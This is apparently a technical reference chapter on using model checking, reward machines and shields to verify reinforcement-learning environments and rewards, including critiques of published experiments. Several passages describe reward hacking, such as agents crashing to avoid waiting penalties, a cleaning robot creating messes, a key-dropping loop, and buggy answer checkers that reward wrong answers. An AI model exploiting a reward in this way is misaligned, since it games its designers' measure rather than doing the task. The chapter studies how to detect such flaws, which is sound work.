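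If the following car makes a decision every half second, it loses only 5 metres and stops with 3 metres to spare. It can start braking at its first decision whether or not the car in front has braked, so a safe strategy now exists. The designer has repaired the model without changing the road or the other car.

The difference between the second and fourth queries depends on how freely the other vehicles can move. Gu and colleagues mention CommonRoad scenarios in which a vehicle's behaviour is unknown or random, but in their model each moving obstacle follows a predefined trajectory. If that trajectory allows only one behaviour, the two queries should give the same answer, and the fourth is useful mainly because it also produces the shield.

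Gu links the possible results to repairs:

| Result | Meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| first query gives a high probability | the stored values are unreliable | improve the sensing before running the other queries |
| first is fine, second or third fails | no safe path, or none that ends at the goal | shorten the decision period, change or add actions, or extend the time limit |
| first three are fine, fourth fails | other vehicles can force the car off its safe path | change the car's behaviour or shorten the decision period |
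| all are fine | a shield exists | start training, possibly with longer decision periods |

Extending the time limit can help only with the third query. If the car can't avoid an accident for ten seconds, it can't avoid one for twenty. Every repair also has to be possible in the real car. Adding a stronger brake to the model makes more queries succeed, but the resulting policy is useless if the car doesn't have that brake.

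The last row of the table can save a lot of training. In 20 seconds, a car that decides every tenth of a second chooses 200 actions, while one that decides every two seconds chooses ten. With five possible actions, ten decisions allow about 10 million sequences, but 200 decisions allow more than 10¹³⁹. Gu suggests starting with a long decision period and a normal sensing period. If the fourth query still finds a shield, the designer can divide the journey at the decision points and train the car separately on each part.

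A shield still doesn't guarantee that the car arrives. In the UPPAAL manual, the query form `control: A[ safe U goal ]` checks whether a strategy can keep the car safe until it reaches the goal, whatever the other road users do. As the first section showed, no strategy can guarantee this for the left turn, because the game allows endless traffic, however unlikely that is. Training can still be worthwhile if this query fails.

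### The experiment with poor sensing

To show that the first step is necessary, Gu made the model less accurate. The controller stored one decimal place instead of four and read its sensors only every two time units. UPPAAL then computed a shield and simulated the car 100 times per setting, choosing at random among the actions the shield allowed.

In two of the three settings simulated, the distance between the car and an obstacle sometimes fell below the threshold for an unsafe situation, even though the shield was active. This never happened in the third setting, which Gu then used for training. Gu concluded that the number of decimal places and the sensing period had been inadequate.

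The result is weaker than it looks because the shield and the test use different limits. The shield forbids collisions, defined as distances below a value TD, while the test counts any distance below 3 · TD as unsafe. If TD is 2 metres, a distance of 5 metres fails the test although the shield permits it. A shield that works perfectly could therefore produce the same result, and only a distance below TD would prove that the car had collided despite the shield. The third setting does suggest that accuracy matters, but the comparison doesn't establish how. A shield computed from coarse values may simply allow different actions from one computed from accurate values.

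A hundred runs are also too few to rule out rare failures. An event with a probability of 3% has about a 5% chance of not occurring in 100 runs, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate in the third setting could still be about 3%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, a shortcut the UPPAAL manual calls the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

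Gu also prints a probability query for this experiment:

`Pr[<=MAXT](<> Dis(AD,Obs) >= 3*TD) under safe`

This query gives the probability that the two vehicles are far enough apart at some moment, which may already be true at the start. Checking that they stay far enough apart for the whole journey requires `[]` instead of `<>`, as in the example `Pr[c<=10; 100]([] safe)` from UPPAAL's *Syntax of Statistical Queries*. The error doesn't affect the reported distances, which come from a separate simulation query.

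The experimenter had deliberately added the faults in this experiment, and the earlier tests of CommonUppRoad found no unexpected ones. Gu and colleagues converted ten scenarios and ran the second and fourth queries on each. Both queries succeeded every time, which supports the conversion but does not show how often they find mistakes in practice. The scenarios were also easy, with a limit of ten time units and starting points close to the goal.

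### Checking an environment without a formal model

Many developers have a simulator or a set of recorded data but no formal model. The simplest precaution is a smoke test, which runs the environment for a short time to see whether anything breaks. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes 100 random actions and checks whether the observations have the expected form. This catches programming errors with little effort, but it would miss the car that drives through an obstacle between two readings, because each reading looks normal.

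A more ambitious method is to look for signs that there is nothing to learn. Xu and Chen (2021), in *A Validation Tool for Designing Reinforcement Learning Environments*, give the example of a company personalising its marketing emails. The actions are different styles and delivery times, the state consists of facts about the customer, and the reward is the value of the customer's purchases. For reinforcement learning to make sense, at least one of these facts should both help predict the reward and be affected by the company's actions.

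The method tests this in four steps:

1. The program collects data by taking random actions.
2. It trains ten neural networks to predict the next state and the reward.
3. It replaces one feature of the state, such as the time since the last purchase, with its average value. If the reward predictions get worse, the feature matters for the reward.
4. It shuffles the actions. If the predictions for a feature change, the feature responds to actions. Neural networks always react a little to changed inputs, so the program compares the change with that in ten further networks trained on shuffled actions.

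Xu and Chen tested the method on seven small artificial environments, and the results matched their expectations in all of them. In one, however, the method classifies state features as useful although no action can change the reward. A hidden factor influences both the state and the reward, while the actions influence only the state. In the email example, payday might make customers open more emails and also buy more. A better subject line could then increase email opens without increasing sales. Xu and Chen acknowledge this limitation and say a positive result is only a sign that the problem is potentially suitable.

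Their method and the model-checking queries find different errors. If a bug disconnected the steering and the pedals, their method would show that no feature responds to the actions, but Gu's second query would still hold for a car standing safely at the line. The environment with the parked truck passes their method's check, because the car's position responds to its actions and helps predict the reward, but the corrected third query fails. Data from random driving are also unlikely to include every rare sequence of events, whereas an exhaustive search of the model covers them.

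### Environments written by language models

Checking whether a task can be completed has become more important as developers use language models to generate training environments. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 generated websites for training agents to shop, book or fill in forms. The sites looked plausible but had an average of 12.4 defects each. Some links led nowhere, some pages contradicted one another, and some tasks needed a button that didn't exist. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. On the rest, an agent gets a low reward however well it acts.

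Their program describes each site as a set of pages, links, database records and tasks. Fixed rules test properties such as whether every page is reachable, and other checkers look for implausible content, contradictions and missing steps. The program then repairs the defects, starting with those that are severe or cause others. It is meant to continue until no critical defect remains and every task can be completed within a fixed number of actions.

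Like Gu's third query, that last condition requires only one path to the goal. Finding one is more informative on these websites than on the road, because most actions have a fixed result and no opponent interferes. After the repairs, 94.8% of the tasks were feasible. Agents trained on the repaired sites also learned better policies and did better on established tests such as WebArena.

Zhang and colleagues can repair a website by adding the missing button, since the site exists only for training. If a task is impossible at a real intersection, adding a lane to the model won't make it possible. The search for a path also doesn't check whether the condition for success matches the instructions. If the task is to buy a red shirt and the program accepts any shirt, the task is feasible but the agent learns the wrong thing.

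### Errors on the way to the learner

Even when the environment is correct, faults between it and the learning program can corrupt the data. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) studied such faults in four simulated control tasks by rounding values, delaying them by a step or swapping them between copies of the environment. The first two faults resemble the rounding and outdated readings in Gu's car.

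The learning curve, which plots the agent's reward during training, rarely revealed the problem. When only some values were wrong, requiring a minimum improvement caught at most 10% of faulty runs, and comparing the curve with ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. When the experimenters replaced every reward with zero in a pendulum-balancing task, the log showed a total of zero, the best possible result, but the agents' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

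Gou and Lu kept a record on each side and compared the two step by step, which caught the fault in all 585 runs where they tried it. Keeping the records added about 3% to the training time in the pendulum task. They compared the records only after each run had ended, so unlike Gu's queries, the comparison couldn't prevent a wasted run.

Many of the faults did little damage. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both tests of the learning curve, 723 produced policies that scored within or above the normal range for fault-free runs. An error in the data therefore doesn't always justify retraining, although Gou and Lu caution that faults may do more damage in harder tasks and on real robots. Their comparison can't find mistakes inside the environment. If a simulator lets a car drive through a parked truck and reports a clear road, both records will show a clear road and the comparison will find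 no difference.

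## How can model checking help to design a reward?

Even with a correct environment model, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour from its reward. Gu describes a road on which a permanent obstacle blocks the only route to the goal. If the agent receives a small penalty for each step it waits and a large one for a collision, it may learn to drive into the obstacle. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step it waits and 100 points for a collision, which ends the attempt (the figures are invented). Crashing immediately then loses fewer points than waiting for more than 100 steps. An agent that has learned that the obstacle never moves will crash at once, because waiting first would only add to its penalty.

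This calculation counts every future penalty in full. Many learning algorithms instead multiply a penalty t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The total penalty for waiting forever is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) points, which is 20 for γ = 0.95, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. So with the same two penalties, the car learns to wait if γ is 0.95 and to crash if it is 0.999.

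A time limit can also affect which behaviour a reward favours. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to cross a grid of 36 squares while an adversary tried to collide with it. The agent lost 1 point per step and 100 for a collision, gained 100 at the goal, and had at most 100 steps. Without discounting, an agent that couldn't reach the goal would lose about as much by wandering until time ran out as by colliding immediately. With a limit of 200 steps, it would lose less by colliding. Nothing blocked the goal permanently in the experiments, so the problem may never have arisen. The paper uses PRISM to check the trained policy, not the reward.

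A model checker can find this kind of mistake before training. The designer adds a variable `paid` to the model, which counts the waiting penalties so far, and runs the query

`A[] !crashed imply paid < 100`

The query means that as long as the car has not crashed, its total penalty is smaller than the penalty for a crash. It fails on the blocked road, where the counterexample is a car that waits for 100 steps.

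Here the designer wrote the reward by hand and then checked it. The designer could instead derive the reward from a requirement written in temporal logic.

### From a requirement to a reward

In an MDP, the reward depends on the current state and action, but many requirements also concern the past. One task in the experiments of Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, is to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order on an 8 × 8 grid. Reaching the green triangle is progress only if the agent has already visited the red one, and the agent's position alone doesn't reveal that. A small state machine can record it:

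| Stage | Event that ends it | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing visited | agent reaches the red triangle | red visited | 0 |
| red visited | agent reaches the green triangle | red and green visited | 0 |
| red and green visited | agent reaches the blue triangle | finished | 1 |

A reward machine, an idea that *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) credits to Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018), has a finite set of states and a set of propositions, such as "the agent is at the red triangle". One function determines the next state from the current state and the propositions that are true. Another gives a reward for each change of state. The machine can also have an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure that the agent can't undo, such as touching a circle when the task forbids it.

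The agent learns in the product of the environment and the machine, where each state pairs a grid square with a machine state, such as "at the green triangle, red visited". The grid has 64 squares and the machine has four states, so the product has 256 states. In the product, the reward depends only on the current state and the next one, so ordinary learning algorithms work again.

Parac and Ardon compared the reward machine with rewards from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. This model assessed progress or success on the whole task. Agents with the reward machine completed the sequence of triangles in every test. The best agents without one succeeded in 31% of tests, even though they had their own memory.

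A program can automatically convert a requirement in temporal logic into a finite automaton. *Do It for HER* (2026) describes this conversion as a widely adopted solution. If the task has an end, the agent can earn 1 point when the automaton first reaches an accepting state, and its expected reward is then the probability that it satisfies the formula. Endless tasks, such as visiting the three triangles repeatedly, need a different condition. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses an automaton whose runs satisfy the formula if they visit accepting states infinitely often.

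Discounting can make the policy with the highest expected reward differ from the one most likely to satisfy the formula. In the left-turn example, suppose the formula requires the car to complete the turn without a crash, and the car earns 1 point for doing so. A car that waits succeeds with probability 1 and a car that turns at once succeeds with probability 0.98, but the car that waits gets its point later. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is about 0.979 for waiting and 0.98 for turning at once, so the agent learns to turn at once. With γ = 0.999, the reward for waiting rises to about 0.998, so the agent learns to wait.

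The designer therefore has to set γ close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) finds the same limitation in several methods, including one by Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019). These methods learn policies that become optimal for the formula only as certain algorithm settings approach a limit.

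The construction in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a firmer guarantee for requirements with numbers and deadlines, such as "from some point on, whenever this value falls below zero, it must recover within one time unit." Any policy whose expected reward reaches the maximum of 1 satisfies the requirement with probability 1. A designer can't confirm from test runs that a policy reaches this maximum, because one with an expected reward of 0.999 would usually pass a hundred of them.

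*Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) sets the penalty for violating the specification at β / (1 − γ), which is the total discounted penalty for receiving a penalty of β at every step forever. So if no step's penalty exceeds β, violating the specification can never bring a smaller total penalty than waiting. On the blocked road with γ = 0.999, the formula gives a collision penalty of at least 1,000 instead of 100.

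### What an agent can learn from a finite amount of data

Even a correct reward derived from logic can be impossible to learn with a guarantee. Yang and colleagues show why with an agent that has two buttons and must eventually reach a goal. One button takes it to the goal with probability p, the other takes it to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent can tell the buttons apart only after one of them has had an effect. Until then it has to guess, and it will be wrong half the time.

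To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent needs at least

N = ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

trials. For δ = 0.05, that is 22 trials if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. An agent that doesn't know p can't tell when it has tried often enough, and no fixed number of trials is sufficient for every p.

Yang and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every formula in linear temporal logic that is not decidable within a fixed number of steps, such as "eventually reach the goal" and "never crash". "Don't crash in the next 100 steps" is decidable after 100 steps, so an agent can learn it with a guarantee. The limit holds even if the agent has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. In tests with existing algorithms, the number of samples needed for a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

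The theorem concerns environments about which nothing is known in advance. A guarantee becomes possible again if the designer can give a minimum probability for every transition that exists, an assumption that some shields built from data also require. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model checker that has the complete model, because the checker calculates the probability of reaching the goal instead of learning from samples.

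Another option is to accept the discounted reward. Agents can learn ordinary discounted rewards with a guarantee, and Yang and colleagues conjecture that this extends to the relaxed formulas with fixed settings. But the guarantee then covers only the relaxed requirement, and for the left turn with γ = 0.99, the best policy under that requirement is to turn in front of the other car.

### Verifying a reward and then enforcing it

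Most developers still write rewards by hand, often with several goals that pull in different directions. Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, in *MOVEMO*, presented a method for checking such rewards in 2018. It has four steps:

1. The designer models each goal as a state machine in UPPAAL and assigns a reward to each of its states.
2. UPPAAL checks the reward against the designer's requirements. Simple automata stand in for the environment and produce every value of speed, position or damage within a given range. If a requirement fails, the designer studies the counterexample and corrects the reward.
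3. A program translates the verified model into a monitor, which runs alongside the learning agent and calculates its rewards. The monitor uses a tool called LARVA.
4. The monitor also records which states the agent visits during training.

The automatic translation in the third step addresses a common source of error. A designer who verifies a model of the reward and then reprograms the reward in another language may introduce new mistakes. If the translation is correct, the agent receives the reward that UPPAAL checked.

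Mallozzi and colleagues tested the method in the racing simulator TORCS. Their reward had six automata with 21 states in total. It encouraged the car to stay in the middle of the road, drive at 100 km/h and slow down for bends, and it penalized damage, getting stuck and driving too close to other cars. They report that the checks helped them fix mistakes in the reward.

The two requirements printed in the paper show that the queries also need checking. One is meant to ensure that the speed reward is negative whenever the car deviates from its target speed by more than 10 km/h. The formula tests whether the target speed minus the actual speed is greater than 10, so it covers only cars that are too slow. If the target is 100 km/h and the car is travelling at 150 km/h, the difference is −50, and the speed reward could be positive without violating the formula.

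The other requirement is a positive total reward when the car is undamaged, in the middle of a straight road and less than 10 km/h from its target speed. The printed formula applies only when the speed error is below 10 and the target speed minus the actual speed is above 10. If the speed error is that same difference, these conditions can't both be true. An "if–then" statement whose condition is never true always holds, so the check would succeed even if every reward were negative. The mistake may be only in the printed version. A designer can detect this problem with a query of the form `E<> condition`, which tests whether the condition can ever be true.

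In the simulator, Mallozzi and colleagues compared their reward with an existing one, which favours speed along the track and penalises sideways movement and distance from the middle. The agent had to learn to complete 20 laps. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions:

| | Existing reward, no other cars | Verified reward, no other cars | Existing reward, other cars | Verified reward, other cars |
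|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Attempts needed | 303 | 146 | 1,313 | 926 |
| Time in the middle of the road | 61% | 84% | 47% | 61% |
| Time stuck | 5% | 5% | 30% | 37% |

The agent learned faster with the verified reward, but the comparison doesn't show that verification was the reason, because the new reward also gave more detailed guidance, such as encouraging the agent to steer hard when stuck. Measuring the value of the checks would require training some agents with the new reward as it was before the corrections and others with the corrected version.

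### Safety, progress and comfort in one automaton

Gu combines three goals in a single reward automaton, ranking safety above progress and progress above comfort. The automaton keeps a score for each goal. In the normal state, S1, all three scores rise by 1 per time unit. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton moves to S4, where the safety score falls and the other two stay the same. The progress score falls in S3, and the comfort score falls in S2.

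Gu checks the automaton together with the model of the car, using four queries (slightly simplified here):

| Query | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `A[] !safe imply S4` | if the car is too close to an obstacle, the safety score falls |
| `A[] !prog && safe imply S3` | if the car is safe but makes no progress, the progress score falls |
| `A[] !comf && prog && safe imply S2` | if only comfort is lacking, the comfort score falls |
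| `A[] S4 imply w1*iSa + w2*iCo + w3*iPr <= 0` | in an unsafe situation, the weighted total is not positive |

In the last query, `iSa`, `iCo` and `iPr` are whole-number scores for safety, comfort and progress, and `w1` to `w3` are their weights. The ride is uncomfortable if the car accelerates or turns too hard, for example at more than 80% of its maximum.

The second query, which Gu explains as a punishment for moving away from the goal, also punishes standing still, because a car makes progress only if its distance to the goal has become smaller. A car that waits correctly for oncoming traffic therefore loses points, much like the car on the blocked road.

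The last query is meant to prevent other rewards from compensating for unsafe behaviour. Suppose all weights are 1 and the car drives normally for ten time units, then gets too close to an obstacle. Each score is 10 when the automaton enters S4, so the total is 30 and the query fails. Different positive weights can't solve this, because all three scores are positive at that moment. If the safety score falls by 1 per time unit, the total takes another 30 time units to reach zero.

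The designer could repair the automaton by lowering the safety score to −20 or less on entry to S4, which would cancel the 20 points for progress and comfort. Or the designer could decide that the requirement was too strict, since under it one close approach would wipe out the reward for any amount of good driving. A weaker requirement is that the total must fall for as long as the situation is unsafe. The automaton already meets this requirement, except when the car collides.

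**The collision rule.** When the car collides in S4, the automaton divides the safety score by a large number, such as 100. The effect depends on the score at that moment:

| Safety score before the collision | After | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | −49.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −50 | −0.5 | +49.5 |

A collision brings the car's safety score almost to zero, which penalizes the car if the score is positive but rewards it if the score is negative. The score becomes negative if the car stays too close to an obstacle for long enough. In the example, after 60 time units in S4 the safety score is −50 and the total is −30. A collision then raises the total to 19.5. Subtracting a fixed amount for each collision would avoid this, and the designer could check the new rule by storing the old score and requiring the new one to be lower after every collision. Gu points out that the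 collision rule is unnecessary when a shield prevents all collisions, so the fault matters only for an agent that trains without such a shield.

Gu also used the automaton to design an ordinary reward function. The queries, which took less than 20 seconds, exposed weights that broke the order of priorities, for instance because the reward for progress outgrew the punishment for unsafe situations. (The next section compares the effects of the automaton and the function on training time.) The final function is

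10 · safe + (5 + 100 · goal) · prog + comf

where each word stands for 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Away from the goal, the weights respect the order, since progress and comfort together are worth 6 points and safety is worth 10. At the goal, progress is worth 105 points. A car that arrives dangerously close to an obstacle can therefore score 106, while a safe car just short of the goal scores at most 16. None of the four queries covers this case, because they check the automaton and not the function.

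Gu writes that designing the reward function without the automaton would have taken much longer. That is plausible, but the paper has no comparison with a designer who worked without the automaton.

### Are the priorities right?

A model checker can show whether a reward agrees with the stated priorities, but not whether those priorities are right. Mallozzi and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it cleans something up. The robot may learn to make messes so that it can clean them up. A check that cleaning always earns a positive reward would still pass, because the requirement contains the same mistake as the reward.

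It can sometimes help to require, more generally, that no loop earns points. The robot's trick is a loop that starts and ends with a clean floor and earns points each time. A model checker can search for such loops without a definition of cleaning. But some loops should earn points, such as the rounds of a robot that delivers parcels and returns to its starting point.

Every numerical reward also sets a trade-off between its goals. In the left turn, where a completed turn earns 10 points and each step of waiting loses 1, the crash penalty has to exceed about 96 points for waiting to be the better choice. If turning at once led to a crash in only 2 of 1,000 attempts instead of 20, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,046. A probabilistic model checker can calculate both thresholds from the model. It can't determine how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which is open to debate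 when the risk is very small or when progress conflicts with comfort.

Fixed priorities can also be too rigid. A traffic rule may forbid crossing a solid line, but if a broken-down truck blocks the lane, crossing carefully may be better than waiting for hours. Gu lists breaking soft rules for the sake of important goals as future work and leaves open how reward automata could help.

### Rewards written by language models

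Some researchers now use language models to write reward machines. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description and an image of each task. The model produced the reward machine, a short instruction for each stage, and code that detects events such as "the agent has the key". A second model criticised the draft over several rounds, and a person could correct it. In three hard tasks with keys and locked doors, an agent with these rewards almost always succeeded, while the agents without them made no progress.

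Success in training is only indirect evidence that a reward is correct. To assess reward machines directly, Creus Castanyer and colleagues had open language models of various sizes write them for 1,000 tasks and asked another language model to judge the results. Larger models did better, but the judge can also make mistakes. The researchers mention formal verification as a future way to automate corrections.

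Parac and Ardon used a stricter test. They had the model Gemma-4-31B write machines for 12 tasks, ten times each, and checked whether each was equivalent to an expert's machine for every possible sequence of events. Of the 120 generated machines, 114 were equivalent and six were malformed. When the model received the experts' list of propositions, all 120 were equivalent. However, Parac and Ardon trained their agents with the experts' machines, so their training results don't test the generated ones. The comparison also requires a correct machine, and a developer who already has one doesn't need a language model to write it.

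Without a reference, a developer could still check general properties. Suppose a generated machine gives the agent 1 point for picking up the key and 1 point for opening the door, but returns to its first stage if the agent drops the key. The agent can then earn unlimited points by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it. The query `A[] total <= 2` would fail, and the model checker would return this sequence as a counterexample. Reward machines are small, so the check should take little time.

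Other researchers rely on tests. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses measurements from training to detect faulty rewards and revise them, so some training has to take place first. It also reports false alarms in movement tasks that have no clear criterion for success. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) deals with rewards used to train language models, which often come from a program that checks answers to mathematics or coding problems. Realistic bugs in these programs let wrong answers earn high rewards. The paper recommends testing the program with many unusual inputs before training, a technique called fuzzing. Fuzzing works directly on the program and needs no formal model, but it can't prove that no bugs remain.

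A reward machine also depends on the component that detects events, which a check of the machine alone doesn't cover. If the code reports an open door whenever the agent stands next to one, even a flawless machine will reward the agent while the door is still shut. Mistral-Small, one of the models that Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested, was better at writing machines than at writing this code. Parac and Ardon used a vision-language model to detect events in images and allowed for its errors by tracking how likely the machine was to be in each stage. In most tasks, the agents did about as well as agents with perfect event detection. But in a task where a robot arm had to close and lock a drawer and a window, the success rate was 53%, compared with 97% with perfect detection, because the vision-language model often failed to recognise when the drawer and window were closed.

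## How do shields and pre-training checks compare on the same task?

Environment checks, reward checks, shields and checks of the trained policy deal with different mistakes. We can compare them by introducing one fault at a time into the left-turn task and working out how each method would handle it.

### Six faults in the left turn

In the table, "reveals" means that the designer finds out about the fault, "prevents" means that the fault remains but causes no crash, and "misses" means neither. The entries apply when each method works alone and the designer has stated the right properties. They are this reference's own analysis, based on how the methods work, and not experimental results.

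| Fault | Pre-analysis | Reward check | Shield | Verification after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing is too coarse | reveals | misses | misses | misses if it uses the stored readings |
| A parked truck blocks the only route | reveals | misses | prevents a crash, but the car never arrives | reveals, after wasted training |
| The reward puts progress above safety | misses | reveals | prevents | reveals the crash risk but not its cause |
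| The agent explores dangerously | misses | misses | prevents | misses |
| The other car behaves adversely | reveals if no safe strategy exists | misses | prevents if a safe strategy exists | reveals |
| The trained network errs in a rare state | misses | misses | prevents if the error is unsafe | reveals if the model includes the state |

Coarse sensing is hard to detect because most of the methods rely on the same sensor readings. If the car can pass through an obstacle between two readings, a shield computed from those readings may permit it, and an exhaustive check of the trained policy will find no collision. The first query of the pre-analysis can reveal the mismatch because it compares the readings with the physical car. A designer could also simulate the trained policy and measure the physical distance, but only after training.

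With a truck in the side road, a shielded car stays safe and waits at the line in every episode. A check after training gives a probability of 0 for completing the turn, which could mean either that the task is impossible or that the policy is bad. To find out which, the designer has to calculate the highest probability of completing the turn under any policy. This doesn't require a trained policy, so the designer could have done it before training.

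If the penalty for a crash is only 50 points, an unshielded car learns to turn at once and crashes in 2% of attempts. A shield blocks the early turn, so the car learns to wait despite the faulty reward. However, the shield also hides the fault, and the car would learn the early turn if it continued training without the shield. If the reversal instead puts comfort above progress and makes the car prefer to stand still, a shield doesn't help, because standing still is safe.

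Of the two methods, only a shield prevents dangerous exploration. With the probabilities from the first section, a car that chooses at random crashes in about 12% of attempts, or nearly 60 times in 500. A larger penalty doesn't prevent the first crash, because the agent has to crash to learn from the penalty. The final policy can pass every check even if the car crashed dozens of times during training.

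For the adverse driver, the result depends on what the model allows the other car to do. Gu and colleagues require a trained policy to avoid collisions and always reach its goal, whatever the other vehicles do, but the predefined trajectories in their scenarios hardly test this requirement. If a real driver does something the model excludes, none of the four methods accounts for it.

Checks before training can't reveal an error in the trained network because the network doesn't exist yet.

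The columns are not scores, because the six faults are probably not equally common or equally serious.

### A weakness hidden by averages

Verification after training can also miss a rare error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-stage process for collecting evidence that a learning agent is safe. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle should also avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight zones that could damage its cargo.

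The developers trained a neural network for 500 episodes, and its average performance over 1,000 test trials met the requirements. A separate verification team then tested it in 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 trials that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to estimate a Markov chain, which it analysed with PRISM.

| | Required | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
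|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the random trials and the model check but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. The model check probably didn't reveal this because it averaged over many starting positions, most of them harmless. The chain's states include the distance to the obstacle, so the team might have found the weakness by starting the calculation from states where that distance was small.

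The evidence for the weakness is uneven. With 250 trials, a success rate of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference in time spent in unsafe zones is larger, but Imrie and colleagues don't report how much this time varied. They also compare averages with a limit that, as written, applies to every mission, and an average of 15.5 steps doesn't rule out missions with far more than 20.

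The paper also contains a reward formula with a reversed sign. The formula subtracts a cost from the reward, but the cost of a collision is −10, so hitting the obstacle would add 10 points. The vehicle's low collision rate suggests that the program used the correct sign. If it hadn't, a reward check such as `A[] collision imply reward < 0` could have found the error before training.

The formulas for the model checker have a similar problem. The labels for a collision and for reaching the goal are swapped, so one formula, as printed, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended requirements, so this may also be only a printing error.

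When the vehicle failed near the obstacle, Imrie and colleagues advised revisiting the plans for training, testing and verification. They mention post-shielding as a possible remedy for failures that appear once the vehicle becomes part of a larger system. A shield could prevent the unsafe actions near the obstacle if someone could model the vehicle's movements there accurately enough.

### Gu's timings

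Gu measured training time in a left-turn scenario with and without two aids, a shield and a reward automaton. Agents without the automaton used a plain reward function. All agents used Q-learning and trained on a MacBook Pro. The table gives Gu's times in seconds and adds the totals.

| Shield | Reward | Shield synthesis | Learning | Total | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | automaton | 34.8 | 15.1 | 49.9 | 20 |
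| yes | plain function | 34.8 | 16.0 | 50.8 | 20 |
| no | automaton | none | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20 |
| no | plain function | none | 310.8 | 310.8 | 500 |

The two path queries of the pre-analysis took less than 3 seconds together.

Learning took about 20 times as long without either aid as with one. The difference came from the number of episodes, since each episode took between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds in all four cases. Including synthesis time, the shielded agents needed about a sixth as much time as the agent without aids.

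A shield saved no further time when the agent already had the reward automaton. It added 34.8 seconds, but it kept the agent safe during the 20 training episodes, which the automaton can't guarantee.

These results come from one scenario, and Gu reports no repeated runs. Q-learning explores at random, so a single run can be unusually fast or slow. Gu also doesn't explain why 20 and 500 episodes were chosen. In the earlier experiments with CommonUppRoad, Gu and colleagues increased the number of episodes whenever an unshielded policy failed verification, and they timed only the final round. If Gu did the same here, the table leaves out the time spent on any failed rounds.

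Gu chose the plain reward function's weights with the help of the automaton, so a designer without the automaton might have started with a worse function and needed even more training. The automaton gives its three running totals equal weights, while the plain function favours safety and adds a large bonus at the goal. Some of the difference in training time may come from these weights and the bonus rather than from the use of an automaton.

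The timings therefore show only that, in this scenario, runs with either aid took far less training. Measuring the effect of each aid would require repeating the training many times in several scenarios, with rewards that express the same priorities.

The results depend heavily on the scenario. In the earlier experiments, the final round of unshielded learning took less time than shield synthesis, the opposite of Gu's later result. Synthesis time grew exponentially with the length of the journey, while learning time with the finished shield grew only linearly. In the left turn, synthesis would have to take about 8.5 times as long before a shielded agent with the plain reward function lost its advantage in total time. A longer journey could make synthesis that slow, though it would probably also slow down unshielded learning.

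The path queries, which search for a safe path, usually take much less time than shield synthesis. In the ten scenarios of the earlier experiments, the queries took 4.8 seconds in total and synthesis took 61.8 seconds. Synthesis took between 9 and 79 times as long as the path query in six scenarios. In the other four, synthesis took less than half as long as the query, but both finished within half a second.

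However, a safe path existed in all of these scenarios and in Gu's later one. A search can stop as soon as it finds a safe path, but it has to rule out every path to prove that no safe one exists. The queries are most useful when the task is impossible, but the experiments didn't measure how long they take on impossible tasks.

### Where the methods overlap

Developers compute a shield before training, so a failed synthesis also serves as a check of the environment, as in Gu's pre-analysis. But it doesn't show where the fault lies, which Gu describes as a problem in CommonUppRoad, where the cause could be a sensor error or the control logic. The path query narrows down the cause by showing whether the model contains any safe path. The cause matters because lowering the safety requirement, which Könighofer and colleagues suggest when no shield exists, would be the wrong fix for a typo in the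 car's braking force.

After a successful synthesis, the query `E<> goal() under safe` tests whether the car can reach the goal using only the actions the shield allows. It fails if a truck blocks the road or if the shield is so strict that it blocks the only route. The model needs no extra variable to record crashes, because the shield already excludes any crash that the controller's readings would show.

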